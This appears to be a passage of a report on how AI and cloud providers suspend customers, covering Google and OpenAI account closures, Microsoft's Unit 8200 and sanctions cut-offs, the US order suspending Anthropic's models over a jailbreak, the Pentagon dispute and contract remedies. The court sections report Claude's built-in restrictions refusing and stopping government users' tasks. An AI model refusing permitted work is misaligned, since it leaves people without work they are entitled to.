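On November 28, a developer named Noah posted that Google had disabled his account. Millions of people saw the post, and developers who remembered February quickly assumed the worst. According to Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, Noah said that Antigravity had blocked him from using its models until he completed an identity check, and that he lost the account while trying to complete it. It was a secondary account, but Google had disabled all of it, not only Antigravity.

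The notice on Noah's screen gave as its reason that the account seemed to belong to a group of accounts that someone, possibly a bot, had created or used to break Google's policies. Copes (2026) adds in *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* that, according to the notice, Google would consider deleting the account from October 24, 2027 onward.

Google restored the account within a day. On November 30 it called the suspension "a mistake on our part" that had nothing to do with AI use. It explained that its automated systems look for signs of hijacked accounts and sometimes flag an innocent customer. Mohan said the systems had reacted because the account had started a trial after a long period of inactivity. Noah agreed that Antigravity had not caused the ban. The reason Google first gave him was therefore wrong, and he could hardly have answered it, because he would have had to prove that he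 was not running a network of bots.

Google made the mistake and is also the source of the explanation, but Noah's account of what he had done matches it. Outsiders can't establish the cause more firmly than that. The explanation should reassure people who feared that ordinary use of Gemini had triggered the ban. It is less reassuring for anyone who plans to start using an agent on an old account, because Noah was doing roughly that.

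Developers' main complaint, as Sharma summarises it, is that a ban from Google can take away email, photos and the means of resetting passwords for other services, as well as the coding tool they would lose in a ban from Claude or Codex. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, complained that Google could ban an account with "No warning. No due process." Some developers recommended opening a throwaway Google account before trying a new Gemini model. The advice is understandable, but a system that searches for fake accounts might well flag a new one with no history.

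If the lamp shop ran its agent on a Google account, one false alarm could cut off its access to the model, the mailbox and the agent's logins to other services.

A second complaint that weekend showed how a freeze on one service can affect others. Ed Andersen, another developer, said that Google froze his payments account after he tried to pay with his phone in a convenience store. The freeze stopped his advertising income and led YouTube to suspend him from the programme that pays video makers. Andersen did not say he had lost his whole Google account, although many people who shared the story assumed he had. He argued that Google should block only the service with a problem. Google has not publicly explained the freeze, though Logan Kilpatrick, a Google DeepMind employee, contacted him.

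### What Google changed

In its November 30 statement, Google said that when people break the rules for Antigravity or Gemini, its standard approach is to warn them and then disable only that service, but it did not promise to do so every time. On December 1, Google rewrote Antigravity's terms. Copes reports that under the new terms, a violation affects only access to Antigravity, not the rest of the user's Google account, and users can appeal to regain access.

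The new terms also clarify how other companies' tools may use a subscription. Another program may start Google's own unmodified agent and give it work, even when nobody is at the screen. The program may not use the agent's login token to send requests directly to the model, and subscribers may not share or pool accounts. These rules are workable because an operator can tell in advance whether a tool complies, which was difficult for some of the people Google suspended in February.

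But the rewritten terms would not have helped Noah, because they cover people who break Antigravity's rules and he had broken none. Google disabled his account through a separate security system that protects every Google service, and that system can still lock someone out of all of them. Google's remedy for such errors is to let more people unlock their accounts with a code sent to their phones, which Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said would take seconds. That is probably true for people who still have the phone that receives the code. Google also said that a temporary lock does not delete anyone's emails, photos or files.

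Sharma points out that Noah had a viral post and a direct contact at Google DeepMind, while most people in his position have only the appeal form. Google has not said how long an appeal through that form would have taken. A day is therefore a poor estimate of how long an ordinary customer waits.

### What OpenAI's users reported, November 2026

The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. In *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026), EconoTimes collected complaints that OpenAI had closed accounts on November 7, but labelled all of them unverified. The complaints came from people with free API accounts, shared team accounts and $200-a-month Pro subscriptions. Most said they had received no email beforehand and, when they tried to log in, saw a message that their account had been deleted or deactivated. One developer said he or she could no longer open years of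 saved chats.

Another user reported losing a Pro account after five years. ChatGPT was less than four years old at the time, so if the user remembered correctly, the account must have begun as a developer account. Such oddities don't discredit the reports, but they show that little in them has been checked.

OpenAI may have made an error, or it may have been acting against shared accounts. An error is plausible because OpenAI had wrongly suspended accounts in June 2026. Some of the closures may also have been unrelated. The reports don't establish how many people lost access, whether any had broken OpenAI's rules or how many got their accounts back.

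If the users are right about the missing email, they did not get the warning that OpenAI gives organisations under its safety checks. But those checks concern high-risk requests, and a provider might close an account for many other reasons. A person told only that the account is gone when they try to log in cannot tell why, so they don't know what to write in an appeal.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, 2025

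Microsoft's decision is the clearest recent case of a cloud provider acting on a customer's conduct. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The unit was collecting millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank and kept much of the archive in Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands. Sources from the unit told the reporters that the archive had helped officers prepare air strikes.

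Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military once. In May 2025, after months of employee protests, it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also admitted it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to oversee a second review. The reviewers examined Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. They did not look at the unit's stored data, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. On September 25 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the business records supported parts of the Guardian's report, showing that Israel's defence ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services.

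Microsoft then disabled some of a ministry unit's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith said the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and applied this principle in every country. He also said Microsoft had discussed the decision with the ministry.

The cut-off was narrow, as Microsoft kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel and the military remained a customer. No Azure for Apartheid, the employees' campaign against the contracts, welcomed the decision but objected that it covered only a few services and a single unit. Amazon, by contrast, removed everything WikiLeaks kept on its servers and took all of Parler offline. Microsoft could be more selective because the unit's services were on separate subscriptions, and it probably had strong commercial reasons to keep the rest of the ministry's business.

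Microsoft also acted late, seven weeks after the first article appeared. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its archive out of the Netherlands within days of that article, and that sources expected it to go to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft stopped providing the service, but the recordings still existed, and the unit could look for another host. That limits what the cut-off achieved for the people whose calls the unit had recorded. They had no contract with Microsoft, and most could not have known where the recordings were.

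Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting because the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from getting. Microsoft therefore needed outside evidence to know what to look for in its own records, and a customer that no journalist investigated might have continued for years.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Ground | Notice | Explanation | Way back | Main cost |
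|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Distrust of its new owner | 76 days | Public, on the day of notice | New contract | Developers planning to switch |
| Windsurf | Reported sale to a rival; scarce capacity | Under five days, says Windsurf | Public, within days | Different buyer | Windsurf and its free users |
| OpenClaw on Claude plans | Heavy use at a fixed price | About a day | Public | Pay for usage | Subscribers |
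| Noah's Google account | False hijacking alarm | None reported | Wrong at first, then corrected | Restored within a day | Account holder |
| OpenAI accounts, November 2026 | Unknown | None, say most users | A message at login, say users | Unknown | Account holders |
| Israeli military unit | Mass surveillance of civilians | Not public | Public letter to staff | Talks with Microsoft | The unit, after it moved its data |

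The length of notice had little to do with how serious the accusation was. SpaceX got 76 days although OpenAI said it could not trust the company, while Noah had done nothing wrong and seems to have got none. Giving no notice is sometimes reasonable, because a warning would give someone who has hijacked an account time to copy or delete everything in it. The provider then has to lock the account before investigating, so the customer depends on a quick review afterwards.

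No outsider made the final decision in any of these cases. OpenAI and SpaceX settled theirs by negotiation, and Windsurf regained access only after a different company had bought it. Microsoft came closest to an independent review when it brought in a law firm, but it chose the firm and decided what to do about the findings. For individual customers, publicity seems to have mattered more than any formal appeal. Noah and Steinberger both posted their suspension notices and regained access within a day.

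The large customers could also avoid much of the disruption or pass it on. Cursor could offer its users other models, and Unit 8200 had time to move its archive. Subscribers who ran an agent on a fixed monthly plan had to pay more or do without it. Developers who relied on Cursor's background agents could not keep them running with an OpenAI key of their own.

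## What happens when a government orders or forces a cut-off?

A government can cut people off from an AI model by ordering the provider to stop serving them, or by threatening penalties that lead a cautious provider to stop on its own. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreigners, and the company switched them off for everyone.

### The order of June 12, 2026

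Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick told the company that it needed a government licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

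Anthropic suspended both models for all users, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published by Anthropic, explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French engineer on a work visa in Chicago counts as a foreign national, and her requests look the same as those of the American at the next desk. If she uses an agent operated by another company, the model provider may not know she exists.

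If the lamp shop's refund agent had been running on Fable 5, it would have stopped that evening, without the 60 days' notice Anthropic promises before retiring a model. Buying the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft would not have helped, because Fable 5 went offline there too. Anthropic's other models kept working, so the shop could have switched to an older one, though without time to test it first.

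The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic described it as a narrow gap that exposed only capabilities other public models already had. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

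Outsiders could not tell who was right, because Commerce published no evidence. Anthropic complained the same night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It later reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing body, had found both the original and the revised safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is true, the case for an emergency order was weak, but Anthropic is the only source for the finding.

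### How access came back

Lutnick eased the order on June 26. His second letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff and for named organisations and their foreign employees. These organisations included large US companies and government agencies. Fable 5, the model that ordinary businesses used, remained unavailable to everyone.

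Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the second letter also recorded Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, and that Lutnick did not elaborate. An agreement that covers releases is much broader than one to fix a single gap in a safeguard.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, or the risk that they would reach the wrong hands. He added that the government had spent two weeks making sure of Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Neither phrase would help another developer avoid the same order. Fable 5 returned on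 July 1, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to more partners, but it was still coordinating with the government over which ones would get it.

Anthropic published four commitments the day the controls ended:

- It will give government partners early access to its most advanced models, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
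- It will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and provide its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The company presented these partly as a continuation of earlier work and partly as new proposals. No public document makes them a condition of lifting the order, but Lutnick had cited a similar promise when he first eased the controls, so the two seem connected.

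Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. An older model answers those requests instead, so an agent that fixes software on Fable 5 may do some of its work with a weaker model than the one its operator chose.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, can send one to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers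 in China. Commerce had never before used one to cover every foreign national in the world.

The letter's legal basis was odd. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. He did not say which such uses the models enabled, and the ban applied equally to people from other countries, such as Canada and Denmark. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That power seems to fit a new AI model better, but it still applies only to exports.

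An export usually crosses a border, but under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in the same lab, the law treats that as an export to China. Whether the rule applies therefore depends on what counts as a release.

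Fable 5 users send text and get text back. They never receive the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds little support for calling this exchange a release. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, although a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

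The government would probably argue that foreign rivals could use a model's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this with Claude. The essay replies that if object code doesn't count as a release just because someone could reconstruct source code from it, an answer shouldn't count as one just because someone could use it for distillation. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so it might justify limits on bulk use, but it hardly justifies barring a foreign user, such as an accountant in Denmark, from asking a single question.

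Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic to Commerce and calls its legal framework plausible on its face. He distinguishes three things that it might be controlling:

- The weights are the clearest case, but they stay on the provider's servers. A control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and leave ordinary users alone.
- Some answers might count as technology, if they contain information necessary to build or use something already under control, such as tools for cyberattacks.
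- Access to the running model is the broadest target and the hardest to fit within the rules.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects to the second theory because Lutnick's letter named the two models but didn't specify any category of answer. Even if the theory is right, a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, and whether they could was the fact in dispute.

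The House had already passed a bill in January, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled US technology. Rozenshtein explains that the House thought this was necessary because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. The vote suggests that many members thought the government lacked this power, though one chamber's vote doesn't settle what existing law means. The bill would also apply only to technology that is already controlled. The Biden administration had put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025. Based on the text of the current rules, the critics have the stronger argument.

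### Who could check the order?

The public learned what Lutnick had written only because Bloomberg obtained his letter and published it on June 16. Two days later, House members wrote to Commerce with questions. Their letter, released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), shows that they relied on public accounts and conversations with experts even to identify the legal power involved.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, acknowledged at a House hearing in July that no other department had formally reviewed the order, S&P Global reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but a letter imposing a licence requirement does not need their approval. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He denied that the order rested on a phone call from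 Amazon's chief executive. Amazon had reported the flaw, and it also invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

Legion LegalTech, a US legal software company and Anthropic customer, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to its platform. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left the judge little to decide. Such cases are hard to win anyway, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion would have had to show that Lutnick had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution.

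Anthropic's customers waited while the company negotiated with the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Negotiating was probably faster than suing, but it left the legal question open, and Commerce could still send the same kind of letter to another provider.

### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed agencies to set up a "voluntary framework" under which developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and agree on "trusted partners" who would also get it early. The order explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement. A separate Just Security article argues that it could not lawfully have created one, because Trump neither cited an existing statute nor obtained a new law from Congress.

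OpenAI, the next company to release a major model, launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying it had limited the launch at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

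Kessler then told the House hearing what might happen to a developer that stayed outside the voluntary process. Companies now knew, he said, that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That remark makes it hard to call the framework purely voluntary.

Commentators on both the left and the right have called this licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says the steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single one did. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls it "de facto involuntary licensing". In *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute worried about what might happen to companies out of political favour. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*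 argues that the government had built the worst kind of licensing, one that is arbitrary and takes effect after customers have come to depend on a model.

The charge fairly describes what OpenAI faced, but it is weaker legally, because OpenAI could have refused the request and Commerce might have struggled to defend a second letter in court. Few companies would take that risk in the week of a launch. An ordinary licensing law would at least specify the standard a model must meet and where its developer could appeal a refusal. OpenAI's customers had no order to challenge. Benkler made the same complaint about the pressure on WikiLeaks' suppliers in 2010.

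The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. It leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it does not apply to a business that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. The framework was still secret on October 13, when the legal publication Lawfare ran Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asked which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether a participating developer may still share its models with other governments. An operator choosing a model today therefore can't find out whether the government can delay its next version, or for how long.

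The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted as this one did. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent, fair and set by statute. Several bills before Congress would create such a process.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

By the time of the June order, Anthropic was already fighting the government over limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been using Claude through Anthropic's partners, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare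 and on mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If the company refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

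Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump instructed every federal agency in a post to stop using the company's technology immediately. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped Amazon, Google and Microsoft from renting Anthropic the computers it runs on, since all three work for the military.

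The government's own staff were among the first to lose service. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to look for alternatives. The Pentagon was the only department with a complaint against Anthropic, which it called a threat, but it gave itself about six months to switch, more time than the civilian agencies got.

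Anthropic sued on March 9, according to Beck's *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. The courts have reached opposite results.

The Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. The judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The entire official justification was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Anthropic saw it only after it sued. The memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military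 operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely dropped this argument, because Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive that "we are very close here" on their draft contract.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered the other law and upheld the exclusion on September 25 by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority accepted that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt whether Claude would perform as needed. It noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into its models, that these had more than once stopped government users from completing a task, and that a dispute had arisen over Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The court found the procedure fair because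 the Pentagon told Anthropic of the exclusion promptly and let it respond afterwards. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not to punish it for its views on regulating AI.

The judges disagreed partly because the statutes differ. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the Washington law covers "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company that openly states its terms. The Washington law also allows notice to come afterwards in urgent cases. The judges also read some of the facts differently. The California judge found that a health agency had run into refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits in the Pentagon's contract, and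 that its chief executive had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation abroad.

Her findings explain those incidents more fully and make the fear of sabotage seem weakly supported. The Pentagon's stronger argument is that an army should not have to wonder whether a supplier will object to a mission. The litigation is over whether the Pentagon could label Anthropic a security risk, which threatens the company's business with others. Nobody in the case disputes that the Pentagon could have bought from another company.

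On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. CCIA, an industry association, makes a similar complaint about uncertainty in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On November 20, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

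Unlike the June order, this dispute got a real review, which took months. The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict. A smaller provider might not have survived the wait, and might have dropped its restrictions as soon as Hegseth made his threat. If the Washington ruling stands, any provider that restricts how a government customer may use a model has to consider that risk.

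Some people saw the June order as another round of the same fight. Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon, but his reaction is not evidence that Lutnick acted for the same reason.

### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

Sanctions affect customers less directly. A government publishes a person's name, and each company then decides what it must stop doing for that person.

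In February 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Anyone who gave Khan financial, material or technological support risked fines or prison. The Associated Press reported in May, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

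Microsoft disputes part of this, saying it never stopped or suspended its services to the court and was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both accounts could be accurate, because the court was the customer and Khan was only an end user. Microsoft's wording leaves open whether it disabled the mailbox or the court's administrators did so after talking to Microsoft.

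The White House had published its reasons for the sanctions, but nobody explained publicly why Khan's mailbox was closed. He could ask the US Treasury to take him off the sanctions list, but he could not appeal the loss of his email because no public order mentioned it. In July, a federal judge in Maine stopped the government, on free speech grounds, from enforcing the sanctions against two American human rights advocates who worked with the prosecutor's office. Her ruling came five months after the sanctions began and protected only those two people.

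Two weeks before the Associated Press story, Microsoft had promised to go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. A sanction on one official doesn't obviously count as such an order. By October 2025, the International Criminal Court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

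Two months after the story about Khan, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian company, because of European sanctions. Nayara runs one of India's largest oil refineries, at Vadinar in Gujarat, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns just under half of the company. The European Union put Nayara on its sanctions list on July 18, 2025. On July 22, Nayara's employees lost their Microsoft email and Teams, a chat and meeting service.

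Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. It argued that it had paid for its licences, that no US or Indian law required Microsoft to act, and that Microsoft had applied its own reading of European law to an Indian company without warning. It also complained that it could not access its own data. India does not recognise sanctions that other countries impose unilaterally, so the cut-off had no basis in Indian law.

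Microsoft never publicly explained its legal reasoning. Its large European subsidiaries must obey EU sanctions, and a company in that position may prefer to cut off service before checking whether the law requires it. But Microsoft restored the service on July 30, while the sanctions were still in force, and said it was talking to the European Union about keeping the service going. This suggests that the sanctions probably did not clearly require the cut-off.

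Nayara got its email back after eight days, as its case was coming before the court, and dropped the suit. No judge ruled on whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut off the service.

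## What legal rights does a cut-off customer have?

The rights of a customer that loses access to a model or cloud account depend first on the contract it accepted at signup. In the United States, that contract settles most disputes, because hardly any other law gives a business customer a right to service, a warning or an explanation. European Union law adds some duties that a contract cannot remove, but they apply more clearly to cloud hosts than to model providers.

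### What the contracts promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover its API, allow it to suspend a customer when it reasonably believes that the customer or any of the customer's users has broken its usage policy. It can also suspend service when providing it has become illegal or much more expensive, or when a supplier has cut Anthropic off. An operator could therefore lose its agents because of a dispute it knows nothing about between Anthropic and a cloud company.

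Anthropic promises "reasonable efforts" to give written notice of a suspension and to resume service once the customer has fixed the problem. It does not promise to give reasons or hear an appeal, and sets no limit on how long a suspension may last. Before ending the contract for a breach, however, it must describe the breach and allow 30 days to fix it. A suspended customer is not entitled to that explanation, even though its agents have already stopped.

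AWS's customer agreement, last revised on June 1, 2026, lets it suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could expose someone to liability or "could be fraudulent". AWS can end the contract if the customer cannot fix the problem, or has not fixed it within 30 days of the suspension. It can also end the contract immediately to comply with a government's request, even if the request is not a formal order that a court could review.

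AWS normally gives former customers 30 days to retrieve their data, but not if it ended their contract for cause. That exception matters most to operators who have no backup elsewhere.

Google Cloud's terms look more generous, but they probably let Google suspend a customer immediately for any policy violation. In the version before a September 2026 revision, one clause gives the customer notice of a violation and 24 hours to correct it before Google suspends service. But a separate clause permits immediate suspension for breaching any of a list of restrictions, which includes a ban on violating the same policy. Google does promise to explain the basis for an immediate suspension if the customer asks, unless the law forbids it.

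Google's help pages also say that staff answer most appeals within two business days and that a security emergency may lead to suspension without warning. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, found that since September, Google has also been able to end a contract immediately if it reasonably decides that a customer's breach cannot be fixed. ConductAtlas lists no change to the 24-hour rule.

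The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement allowed OpenAI to suspend a customer if the law required it, if the customer broke the rules, or in a security emergency. OpenAI had to make reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, but could skip the warning where reasonably necessary. If a single end user caused the problem, OpenAI could ask the customer to suspend that user. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, whose *OpenAI Business Terms* lists prevention of harm among the new grounds for suspension. That sounds broader than a security emergency.

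| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 text) | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before suspension | Not guaranteed | Reasonable efforts, with exceptions | Notice as it takes effect | 24 hours, with broad exceptions |
| Right to reasons for a suspension | None | None | None | On request |
| Way to dispute it | Arbitration after 45 days | Arbitration after 60 days | No internal appeal in the contract | Appeal form, outside the contract |
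| Ending the contract without fault | 30 days' notice | By not renewing, with 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Most it will pay | 12 months' fees; nothing for suspensions | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees; nothing for downtime | 12 months' fees |

A company that pays $300 a month for a model and earns $40,000 a month from the agents that use it could claim at most $3,600, a year's fees. All four providers exclude lost profits, which would be most of its loss. Anthropic also accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension.

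These limits have exceptions. OpenAI's 2025 terms lift the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Outside Europe, California law governs Anthropic's contracts. Under that law, a company cannot use a contract to limit damages for wilful injury, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025). An unintended error by an automated check would not count as wilful injury.

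Providers also have wide discretion over what counts as a violation. Goodman (2024) writes in *A Principled Approach to Infrastructure Moderation* that hosts' content rules are brief compared with those for app stores. AWS bans content that encourages "serious harm" without defining the term, and Oracle, another cloud company, bans the promotion of "unwelcome or unsociable activities". Most of these clauses require the provider's belief to be reasonable, so a customer can still argue that it was not, but to do so the customer needs to know what the provider believed.

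### How Parler's lawsuit failed

Parler, the social network that Amazon stopped hosting in January 2021, tested such a contract in court. It asked a federal judge in Seattle to make Amazon restore service while the case continued. It claimed that Amazon had conspired with Twitter to restrain trade, broken its contract and improperly interfered with Parler's business.

Parler's contract claim depended on two clauses. The first let either side end the agreement if the other committed a serious breach and failed to fix it within 30 days of being notified. Parler argued that it should have had those 30 days. The second let Amazon end the agreement immediately whenever it had the right to suspend service, which it had whenever Parler was in breach. Parler did not deny that users' posts broke Amazon's rules. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington therefore found that Amazon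 could act immediately, and that it made no difference whether Amazon had suspended or terminated the account.

In effect, the second clause made the 30 days optional for Amazon. In *Court Rejects Parler’s Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, a lawyer thought that result was unfair because a notice period should ordinarily bind both parties. He added that courts have little sympathy for a business that complains about a one-sided hosting contract. Goldman, a law professor, was less concerned and thought Parler had taken an obvious risk by relying on one supplier for a critical service.

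AWS has since narrowed the clause. Under its 2026 terms, it can no longer end a contract immediately just because it has the right to suspend the customer. It must usually wait 30 days after the suspension, unless the customer cannot fix the problem. The change would have helped Parler little, since AWS could still have taken the site offline by suspending it immediately.

The judge also considered whether to order Amazon to resume hosting. A plaintiff asking for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, normally has to show four things:

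- It will probably win the case.
- It will probably suffer harm that money could not repair later.
- The hardship of going without the order outweighs the hardship to the other side.
- The order would serve the public interest.

Parler had failed on the first point, which requires at least a serious case. On the second, it said the suspension threatened its survival, but conceded that money could compensate for much of the harm. The judge also rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making Amazon host violent posts two weeks after the attack on the Capitol.

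A customer who made Parler's concession under a contract like today's may get neither the service nor the money it lost. A judge can refuse to restore service because the customer can claim money later, but the contract excludes lost profits and caps other damages. Lawyers can argue that a capped claim is not an adequate remedy, though a judge may answer that the customer agreed to the cap.

Parler dropped the federal suit on March 2, 2021 and filed a new one in Washington state court, Law Street Media reports. It now wanted money instead of renewed hosting, according to MyNorthwest, and its claims included unfair trade practices and defamation. In the complaint, quoted in Engadget's *Parler sues Amazon again, this time in Washington state*, Parler said it needed the 30 days' notice either to fix the problem or to find another host. Notice can be useful in both ways even to a customer that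 has done something wrong.

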